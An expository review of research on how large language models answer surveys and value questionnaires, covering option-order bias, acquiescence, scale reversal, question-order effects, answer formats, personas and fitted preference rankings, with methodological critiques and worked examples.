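In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and whether a person has given birth in the past year. A model has none of these attributes, so the researchers wanted to see which population its answers resembled. They labelled the options with letters and recorded the probability the model gave each one.

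They then put the options in every possible order, or in thousands of orders when the list was long. A model that ignored the order would choose each of k letters equally often, so the pull of the letter A is

P(A) − 1/k.

With two options, a model that chooses A 80% of the time has a pull of 0.30. All the models showed a substantial pull towards A, strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. The pull remained when the option labelled A was no longer at the top, so at least part of it comes from the letter rather than the position. It therefore differs from the primacy effect in the survey about desirable qualities in a child, where people read a card from the top.

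After averaging over all the option orders, the researchers found that base models divided their answers almost evenly between the options, whatever the question. Americans' answers split evenly when a survey asks their sex, but not when it asks whether they gave birth in the past year. The models therefore seemed to resemble whichever groups gave the most even answers. Earlier studies had interpreted this resemblance as a sign of whose opinions the models had learned.

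Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, asked whether changes in a question shift models' answers as they shift people's. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions and gave them to nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, collecting 50 answers per question. Some pairs differed in a way that changes people's answers, such as a reversed list or a missing middle option. Other pairs differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which don't change people's answers. No model matched the human pattern on all five survey effects, and every model reacted to the typos. Chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to the survey changes but, on average, 81% more to the typos. A shift in a model's answers that looks like a human bias may therefore be a reaction that any change in the text could cause.

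### Forced to take a side

Respondents to the Political Compass Test agree or disagree with 62 statements and have no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten of those studies used prompts meant to make the model pick a single answer. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models the researchers tested never picked a single answer, and the most compliant model did so for only 76% of the statements. Replies that did not pick a single answer were rarely refusals. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95 included a statement that the model could not hold opinions, and 63 presented arguments for both sides.

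The wording of the instruction also affected whether Llama 2 models complied. They did when told to answer with a label, but not when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 hardly ever complied with any version.

Röttger and colleagues then tested two models that did comply, rewording only the question that introduced each statement, for example from "What is your opinion" to "What is your view". Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B on 14. Each model's overall position shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test.

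Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. Defenders of the fixed format rely on this kind of consistency. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the test by citing David Rozado's finding that models' political leanings keep the same direction across questionnaires. A model's overall leaning can keep its direction even when many of its individual answers change, because it is an average over 62 statements.

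When Röttger and colleagues asked for a short text with a clear stance, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement. The researchers report that about two thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right. But this result depends on how the test words its statements, because a model that stops agreeing with a left-wing statement moves to the right. A habit of agreeing in the fixed format, or of disagreeing in short texts, would produce the same pattern without any difference in political views. In an earlier study that Röttger and colleagues review, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the researchers negated the statements, which supports this possibility.

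### Opinions compared with facts

These early studies used questions about opinions or personal details, so they couldn't show whether answers to such questions change more with the prompt than answers to questions with a right answer. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question using instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Three datasets had an answer key and three covered opinions or values, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. For each question, they measured consistency as the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer.

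| What changed | All questions | With an answer key | Opinions and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.407 | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Option labels | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.808 | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.935 | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.933 |

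Opinions were less consistent in every row, but the gap was much larger for changes in presentation than for changes in wording.

The top row is hard to believe. A model's consistency must be at least as high as the share of variants it answers correctly, so a mean consistency of 0.485 on the questions with an answer key would mean that the models were right less than half the time. That is low for recent models of these families, since the tests include school science. The scoring may be the reason. Kamal and colleagues describe translating substituted labels back into the options they stand for, but for reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer. If their program compared letters, a model that chose the same option every time would appear to change its answer whenever that option moved.

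Other evidence does show that option order matters in newer models. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a study by Rupprecht and colleagues that gave World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews. Almost all the models favoured the last option, whereas people reading a written list tend to favour the first.

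Kamal and colleagues explain the gap between facts and opinions by suggesting that models have nothing to keep their opinions fixed. A model that has learned the answer to a science question has a reason to choose it wherever it appears, while a model asked for an opinion may use the labels and order as clues to what the questioner wants. Token probabilities can produce a similar gap even if the model infers nothing about the questioner. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and listing an option last adds 1 to its logit. On a factual question, the correct option might lead by 4 before this bonus, which gives it a probability of 99% when listed last and 95% when listed first. On an opinion question, if an option leads by only 0.5 before the bonus, moving it from last to first lowers its probability from 82% to 38%, and the most likely answer changes.

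If models shift because their top answer has only a narrow lead, they should shift most when their answers are most divided. Tjuatja and colleagues found that uncertain models were unlikely to show significant shifts, although people do shift more when they are less sure of their opinions. A narrow lead therefore explains the shifts at most partly.

The way consistency is measured may also play a part. Moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" lowers consistency as much as moving to "strongly disagree", and questions with an answer key have no such neighbouring options. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight prompts produced inconsistent answers on 56.3% of 249 World Values Survey questions. But on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or those next to it, so many of the inconsistencies were small.

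Even near-synonyms can change a model's answer when they express the judgment a question asks for. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) reports that Google's LaMDA gave divergent answers in 2022 to versions of a question about family that used "important", "not important" and "unimportant". PaLM, another Google model of that year, was similarly sensitive to whether Johnson asked how important or how unimportant religion was in its life. Johnson treats the versions as nearly equivalent, but "How unimportant is religion in your life?" suggests that the speaker expects it to be unimportant, and a person might react to that too.

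### Saying yes to both

Survey researchers detect acquiescence by pairing a statement with a reverse-worded one, and the same two answers can be used to correct for it. If agreement is a with the statement and a′ with its opposite, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then

acquiescence = (a + a′ − 1) / 2, and corrected agreement = (a + 1 − a′) / 2.

If a model's agreement is 0.7 with a statement and 0.5 with its opposite, its acquiescence is 0.1 and its corrected agreement is 0.6. The method assumes that acquiescence raises both answers equally and that the statements are exact opposites. "Taxes are too high" and "taxes are too low" fail the second assumption, because someone can reject both without any bias.

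Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish. The questions were about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, so they measure a response habit rather than political or moral attitudes. Tjuatja and colleagues had looked for acquiescence with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree", where the meaning of a yes can be unclear. Braun used that form and four others: a neutral choice between two named options, a plain yes/no question, "Do you agree that..." and "Do you disagree that...".

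In English, models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31–203% more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral question. Braun concludes that they lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The increase may partly be an order effect, because the option equivalent to "yes" came first in the neutral question.

The answers to the "Do you disagree" question don't support the conclusion. Braun compares how often the models answered "no" with how often they chose "void" in the neutral question. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the comparison should be with "valid". On that comparison, all five models answered "no" less often than they chose "valid" in the neutral question.

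The usual test for acquiescence needs no neutral question. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree", so its yeses across the two wordings should equal the number of questions, which was 3,394 in English. Braun's counts give these totals:

| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Total, as share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 126% |
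| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 98% |

In English, most of these models tend to answer yes to agree-or-disagree questions. Four of the five answered yes to both wordings on at least a fifth of the questions, while GPT-4o was close to balanced. All five totals exceeded 100% in Polish, but in German they ranged from 85% to 134%.

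The cause may differ from the one in people. Llama-3.3-70B can't simply have overlooked the "dis" in "disagree", because it would then have said yes to both wordings about equally often. The word "disagree" may itself suggest that something is wrong with the clause. Braun tried only one prompt for each wording, so another phrasing could change these totals.

### Turning the scale round

Reversing a scale tests whether a model follows the labels or the numbers. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave six open models a 30-item questionnaire that 1,282 Norwegians had answered on a scale from 1 to 6. The items measure how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each answer, the researchers averaged the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. They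 then reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant the strongest agreement, and subtracted each answer from 7 to convert it back to the original scale. A model that followed the labels would get the same scores both ways.

The questionnaire also contains two items that an attentive person should answer in a predictable way. Three of the models failed this check on the ordinary scale, although some of them had average scores close to people's. Qwen3-8B had a 99% probability of passing on the ordinary scale but only 30% on the reversed one, which suggests that its choice of digit depended little on the labels. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-14B passed on both scales.

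Even these two models gave noticeably different moral profiles. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each profile was from the Norwegian average using the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where people vary a lot. When they reversed the scale, the distance fell from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. With five scores, the Norwegians' average distance from their own mean is almost exactly 5, so Gemma looks slightly less typical than the average Norwegian on the original scale and considerably more typical on the reversed one.

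The researchers couldn't tell which profile was closer to the truth, so they averaged the two. Averaging removes a steady preference for higher digits. If a model's judgment is 4 and the preference adds 0.5, the model answers 4.5 on the ordinary scale. On the reversed scale, the judgment becomes 3 and the answer 3.5, which converts back to 3.5. The average of 4.5 and 3.5 is 4, the original judgment. Averaging can't recover a judgment from a model that ignores the labels.

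Reversing the answer options had a much smaller average effect in *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), a benchmark that gives 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes. Reversal raised the average rate of authoritarian answers by 0.03 when models chose an option (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.13) and lowered it by 0.03 when they wrote free text that other models scored (−0.15 to 0.06). The models' relative positions also stayed nearly the same when they chose an option, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two orders.

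Stronger models may be less affected by reversal, but the evidence is mixed. Small models had the strongest bias toward the letter A, and Qwen3-14B passed the reversed attention check that Qwen3-8B failed. But Gemma 4 E4B also passed, with only about 4 billion parameters, and Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its response biases. The authoritarianism benchmark also includes several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so its small average shift doesn't come from strong models alone.

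The two studies' designs could explain the difference even if model strength plays no role. Einwiller and colleagues changed the order of the list, while Andersen and Dichas changed what each digit meant. Many of the authoritarianism questionnaires also contain statements worded in opposite directions, so a tendency to pick one end of the list raises a model's authoritarianism score on some statements and lowers it on others, and the effects partly cancel. The moral questionnaire adds up six items per foundation without reversing any, so the effects of a tendency to pick high digits accumulate. Averaging over 17 models can also hide shifts in opposite directions. A direct test would reverse the same questionnaire for several sizes of one model and report how far individual answers move.

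### The question that came before

Answers can also depend on earlier questions. In September 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. 50% said Clinton was when they were asked about him first, and 57% when they were asked about him after Gore. For Gore, the share fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came after Clinton. But the share of people who gave different answers for the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

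Researchers have found this near-equality in 72 sets of human data. They call it the QQ equality, for "quantum question", because a model of judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory predicts it. For questions A and B, with the answers listed in the order asked,

P_AB(yes, no) + P_AB(no, yes) = P_BA(yes, no) + P_BA(no, yes).

Kang tested it on Qwen3-4B with 18 pairs of questions. For each pair, Kang asked the model one question, entered each possible answer into the conversation in turn, and recorded the model's probabilities for the second question. For 13 of the pairs, Kang labelled the answers A and B, then repeated the test with the labels swapped.

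The two sides of the equation differed by no more than 0.02 for only 5 of the 18 pairs. However, on 17 pairs the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in most measurements. If every answer is certain, the two answers in a given order either always differ or never do, so each side of the equation can only be 0 or 1. Swapping the labels changed the verdict on 4 of the 13 pairs. For one pair, the left side minus the right was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other.

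Kang therefore concludes that the probabilities in this test were a poor substitute for a population's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the opposite problem in base models, whose adjusted answers were too evenly divided.

Satisfying the equality wouldn't show much about a model either. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question independently. If the chances of a yes are p and q when each question comes first, the two answers differ with probability

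(1 − r) · [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q],

which is the same in both orders. Copying can therefore satisfy the equality while producing large order effects. On one of Kang's pairs, the order moved the share of yeses to each question by 39 percentage points, but the equality still held. Simple copying doesn't explain the human data, though. It predicts larger shifts when the two ratings are further apart, and Kang cites a correlation of only 0.04 between the shifts and that prediction.

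### Choosing, rating and writing

Changing the answer format can reverse a comparison between models. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) reports tests of three small models on 360 questions about short passages. In one passage, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma chose "Undetermined" from a list of options. It strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at maths, but answered "The boy" when it could write freely.

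Mistral showed the most gender bias of the three models when it chose from a list, and the least when it wrote freely. One reason is that models left more questions undecided in free text, which counts as no bias. Undecided is also the correct answer for the half of the passages that don't give enough information to settle the question. But the model that classified the free text also counted refusals and off-topic replies as undecided, so the lower score may overstate the improvement.

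Averaging the ratings also hid bias. On the unclear passages, models often agreed or disagreed strongly when a neutral rating was appropriate, but their stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers cancelled out to an average near zero. People often use a midpoint to avoid taking a side, but these models used it less than the researchers expected.

The format also changed which model seemed closest to American public opinion on 158 survey questions about gender. Gemma came closest with ratings, and Mistral came closest with the other formats. The ratings had a built-in advantage because Merzlyakova and colleagues had models rate their agreement with each option separately, then rescaled the average ratings to add up to 1. A model that gives every option a middling rating therefore seems to represent an evenly divided population, even if it never expresses more than one view.

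Einwiller and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with their responses to 1,000 realistic requests, such as drafting a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. Authoritarian content was much less common in these responses, at no more than about 8% for any model. Across 14 models, its frequency correlated at 0.65 with free-text questionnaire answers (95% interval 0.02 to 0.91) and at 0.01 with fixed answers (−0.47 to 0.61). This favours the free-text format, but the intervals overlap widely. The free-text prompt also told models to reason step by step, which may explain part of its advantage.

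Free text also needs a judge. Einwiller and colleagues used three models and counted an answer as authoritarian only if all three agreed. This panel detected 38% of authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. They corrected for these errors with

true rate = (observed rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03).

The correction changes an observed rate of 10% to 20%, and one of 12% to 26%. It therefore almost triples any error in the observed rate, and some models' intervals extend to 100%. A fixed format avoids this uncertainty but may measure something that matters less outside the questionnaire.

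### Answers in someone else's name

All of these answers came from models without an assigned identity. Researchers also tell models to answer as a particular kind of person, but those answers show how a model portrays that person and shouldn't count as the model's own attitudes.

A persona can also change how a model uses the scale. Andersen and Dichas told models to answer as an adult Norwegian survey respondent, without saying how Norwegians score. Averaged over both scale directions, Gemma's distance from the Norwegian average fell from 3.65 to 2.05. But in at least one model, the persona also produced attentive answers where there had been none, so the difference between that model's scores with and without the persona reflects more than a change in the opinions expressed.

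Giving a model a persona doesn't necessarily make its answers vary as they would in a population. When Kang told Qwen3-4B to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll, its answers were still nearly certain on seven of the eight pairs of questions. The result of the QQ test changed for two pairs.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked a small Phi-3 model to answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, 500 times each. Without a persona, the model's answers already varied less than people's. Adding personas brought its average answers closer to those of most groups but reduced the variation further. The personas also reproduced few of the links between people's opinions. The correlations between questions in the simulated data correlated at only 0.16 with those in the human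 data, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data.

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated older Europeans' answers about retirement and money. Simulations based only on facts such as age, sex and income stayed too close to the population average. Adding about 175 of each person's own survey answers made the variation more realistic, though extreme answers remained too rare.

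The permitted answers limit what a model can report when it simulates a survey respondent. One question asks for the chance of living to a given age and offers only multiples of 10 from 0 to 100. Americans answering similar questions often choose 25 or 75, but a simulated respondent can't choose either from this list, however much information the model has about the person.

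## Do ratings, rankings and choices put a model's values in the same order?

When people rate how important honesty, obedience or good judgment is in a child, most say that each is very important, an answer that a ranking doesn't allow. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) compared the two methods using an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, with the same thirteen qualities as the later experiment on option order. They concluded that ratings and rankings put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but imply different relations among those qualities.

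*The Measurement of Values for Children* gives figures for parents in the same experiment. 655 parents picked the three most desirable and the three least important qualities, then the single best and worst. Another 318 rated each quality on a five-point scale from 0 ("not at all important") to 4 ("extremely important").

| Quality | Among top three, ranking | "Extremely important", rating | Mean rating |
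|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 66.1% | 66.0% | 3.64 |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 41.1% | 40.3% | 3.31 |
| Obeys parents | 31.6% | 44.7% | 3.30 |
| Is a good student | 5.8% | 23.6% | 2.88 |
| Acts as a boy or girl should | 3.4% | 24.8% | 2.71 |

The rank correlation between the two sets of means was 0.97. But even the lowest-rated quality averaged close to "very important", and about a quarter of parents called it extremely important.

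The correlations between qualities differed much more. As in the later experiment, the rankings reflected a single dimension, from conformity to self-direction. In the ratings, all thirteen qualities correlated positively. Conformity and self-direction formed two separate factors with a correlation of 0.68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. This is probably because people use different parts of a rating scale, and someone who rates everything high scores high on both factors. Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, tested this by removing people who had rated all the qualities as highly and equally desirable. The remaining ratings gave results much like those from rankings.

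Rankings also distort correlations, but in the opposite direction. Each person's ranks add up to the same total, so one quality can rise only if another falls. If the ranks of k qualities have equal variance, the correlations between them must average −1/(k − 1), whatever people think. That average is only −0.08 for thirteen qualities, but −0.33 for four.

Krosnick and Alwin took their result as support for rankings. In the 1980 data, characteristics such as education and income also explained 44% of the variation in the dimension behind the rankings, compared with 27% for the ratings. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) argued in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* that ratings are the more valid measure, so researchers still disagreed about which format better measures even people's values.

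### Four values and six choices

Suppose a model rates honesty 7, kindness 7, loyalty 6 and freedom 7 on a seven-point scale. A researcher then asks it to choose between the values in each of the six possible pairs. The ratings predict that loyalty will lose all three of its comparisons. They don't predict a winner in the other three pairs, where the ratings are tied, but the model must still choose one. The table counts wins for three ways the model might break these ties.

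| How the model settles the ties | Honesty | Kindness | Freedom | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over kindness, and both over freedom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each way half the time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Honesty over kindness, kindness over freedom, freedom over honesty | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the top row, freedom is closer to loyalty than to honesty, although freedom and honesty received the same rating. The choices may reflect preferences too small to show on the seven-point scale, or something irrelevant, such as the order in which the options were listed. If the model always picks the first option when it has no preference, asking about each pair in both orders produces the middle row.

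Every row adds up to six wins, and no row would change if the ratings had been 3, 3, 2 and 3. Forced choices therefore can't distinguish a model that cares a lot about all four values from one that cares little about any of them. They also can't show that a model that puts honesty first cares more about it than a model that puts it third.

### Turning choices into scores

The usual way to turn many pairwise choices into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each value i a score θ_i and assumes that

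P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

If i scores 1 point higher than the other value, the respondent chooses i 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. A program finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no zero point. The gaps measure how reliably the respondent chooses one value over another, not how much more that value matters to it, so a model that only slightly prefers honesty but picks it every time will show a very large gap.

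Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve in different units and adjust the scores after each comparison:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)), new R_i = R_i + K · (result − P(i over j)).

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. If two values start at 1500 and K is 32, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. The final ratings depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons.

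Both methods assume a single underlying order. Choices that form a circle, as in the bottom row of the table, are intransitive, so no order fits them. Suppose a model makes each of the three circular choices 80% of the time. The three values then win equally often, so Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for each pair, as if the model were indifferent, although it has a clear preference in every pair.

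### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this approach to 23 models and 500 possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The prompt presented two events, asked which the model would prefer and permitted only "A" or "B" as the reply. The researchers collected 20 answers per pair, half of them in each order. In place of Bradley–Terry they used a model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of event x varies around a mean μ_x with standard deviation σ_x:

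P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted the means and standard deviations to about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and tested the result on others. For GPT-4o, the event with the higher fitted utility was the model's majority choice in 92.0% of the test pairs. For a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, and circular choices fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems.

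The results clearly rule out random answers, but a rough sense of which events are good and which are bad could produce much of this coherence without a fine ranking of 500 events. If a model sorted the events into six equal groups, from worst to best, and chose at random between events in the same group, about one pair in six would fall within a group. The best possible predictions of its choices would then be right 92% of the time, and only about 0.7% of triples would be circular.

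A fine ranking matters for the study's best-known results, which are exchange rates between lives. For N units of a good X, Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X,

and then find the quantities of two goods that have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it directly. A rating would presumably give the two groups equal importance, so here the choice of format decides whether a bias appears at all.

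The size of the exchange rate is less certain than its direction. If two goods have the same slope a, the rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in their b values. If d is 0.5, the rate is 2.7 to 1 when a is 0.5 and 12 to 1 when a is 0.2. So a model whose choices depend only weakly on the number of lives will show extreme exchange rates even when it treats the two groups almost alike.

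### One order or several

A model that makes circular choices may have a single order and make mistakes, or it may use different orders at different times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested both explanations on seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment.

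The test relies on a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Any choices based on a single order, with the same random noise on every item, have this property. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices violated it by more than chance would explain, and keeping the wording and option order fixed didn't remove the violations. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

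This is compatible with the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because their method lets the noise differ between items. Suppose a model's utilities for A and B vary little but its utility for C varies widely. The model could choose A over B 95% of the time, B over C 52% and A over C only 62%, even though its mean utilities have a single order. Those choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, but the majorities don't form a circle. A circular majority, like the one with the athlete, is harder to explain this way.

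Chawla and colleagues propose that a model mixes several consistent orders. Mixing alone can create circles, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed for voting in the eighteenth century. If a model uses the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B equally often, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. In their model, each choice draws order k with probability π_k:

P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · P_k(i over j)],

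where P_k is the Bradley–Terry probability under order k and α_k is the chance of a coin toss instead. They allowed up to five orders and tested the predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single order. Its advantage was largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

On the car dilemmas, the effective number of orders was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 2.6 for the human data and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest figures are the least reliable because they are near the limit of five, and the method recovered five orders poorly in simulations.

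Several orders don't necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B also needed almost five orders for city populations, a question with one right answer. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its orders and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about the city's population. Chawla and colleagues accept that multiple orders reflect confusion in factual tasks, but interpret them as plural values in moral tasks. But confusion about how to compare an executive with an old woman could produce multiple orders too. The mixture also doesn't explain all the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B needed only one order for three of the four tasks and still failed the transitivity test.

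### Allowing a model not to choose

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different option labels and altered punctuation, but all these versions forced a choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models answer that two options were equal or that the answer depended on the situation.

The study covered 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity. Stated values came from asking the models, in the abstract, which of two values should take priority. Revealed values came from each model's choices in 3,000 described dilemmas, not from actions it took. In each dilemma, an AI system must choose between two actions, and an annotating model had listed the values behind each one. Choosing an action counted as a win for all the values on its side and a loss for those on the other,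 and Elo ratings turned the wins and losses into a ranking.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is 16.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
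| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

With 16 values, a correlation of 0.2 means that a value's two ranks typically differ by about six places, which is hardly better than chance. At 0.7, they differ by three to four places. Llama's stated and revealed values therefore look almost unrelated or fairly similar, depending on whether the abstract questions let the model avoid choosing.

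Mahajan and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing weak preferences. Models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. A forced choice turns each of these into a win for one side, as with the three ties in the example of honesty, kindness and freedom. Excluding neutral answers leaves only the comparisons where the model picks a side.

The same explanation doesn't apply to the dilemmas, where leaving out neutral answers eliminated the correlation. Some models gave a neutral answer almost every time. If 95% of the answers are neutral, only 150 dilemmas remain to rank 16 values, and the ranking will be mostly noise. The near-zero correlations show that some models rarely choose a side in dilemmas, but they are poor evidence that these models' stated and revealed values conflict. Negative correlations don't change this, because chance alone would often produce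 a correlation of −0.2 or below across 16 values.

The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to favour the higher value in every dilemma. This rarely brought the ranking from its choices closer to the stated one, and in the Claude models it consistently moved them further apart. A model that followed the instruction perfectly still wouldn't reproduce its stated ranking exactly, because a low-ranked value also counts as winning when it is on the same side of a dilemma as a high-ranked one. But following the instruction should have brought the rankings closer in most cases, so the models probably didn't apply the list as instructed.

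### Choosing between equally attractive statements

A model may also rate every value highly because high ratings make a good impression. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding, and one remedy is to make people choose between statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried this remedy on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their statements were about the Big Five personality traits, so the results apply to values only by analogy.

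GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and their ratings of single adjectives correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The researchers then formed 30 pairs in which the two statements measured different traits and differed in desirability by at most 0.18 points. One pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". In this graded forced-choice format, the tested model answered on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right statement is much more accurate). In the Likert version, it rated the same 60 statements separately.

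Each of nine models answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average shift between the two conditions by the standard deviation of the shifts. Across the nine models and five traits, the shift towards the desirable end was significant in all 45 tests with Likert items but in only 4 of 45 with matched pairs.

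The smaller number of answers can't account for most of the drop in effect size. The paired format collected half as many answers, which makes scores noisier and effects look smaller. But even if noise caused all the variation, halving the answers would reduce an effect of 1.5 only to about 1.1, which would still be highly significant with 50 personas. The paired format was somewhat less accurate, as its scores matched the assigned personalities less closely than Likert scores did, although most correlations stayed above 0.5.

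Matched pairs make faking harder because a model that exaggerates its agreement with both statements equally still makes the same choice. For the same reason, they reveal little about whether a model really is calmer, kinder and more diligent than others all at once. Okada and colleagues use a statistical model designed to recover absolute levels from comparisons, but it can only use the information in the pairs. Their experiment measures how far models can fake on request, not how much they inflate their answers when nobody asks them to.

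### Questionnaires against ordinary responses

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' self-descriptions with their responses to everyday requests. Eight open models completed the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures ten values such as benevolence, power and hedonism. The researchers also used 104 real queries, each with five prepared responses. An earlier study had linked these responses to values by asking 681 people how closely each one matched their own thinking and comparing their answers with their questionnaire scores. Song and colleagues calculated the log-probability each model assigned to each response, then averaged the results by value.

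| Comparison of value rankings | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 |
| Response probabilities and 40-item questionnaire | 0.31 |
| Response probabilities and 21-item questionnaire | 0.28 |

Power ranked higher and hedonism lower in all eight models' response probabilities than on the 40-item questionnaire. Correcting for response length didn't remove the gap between the methods.

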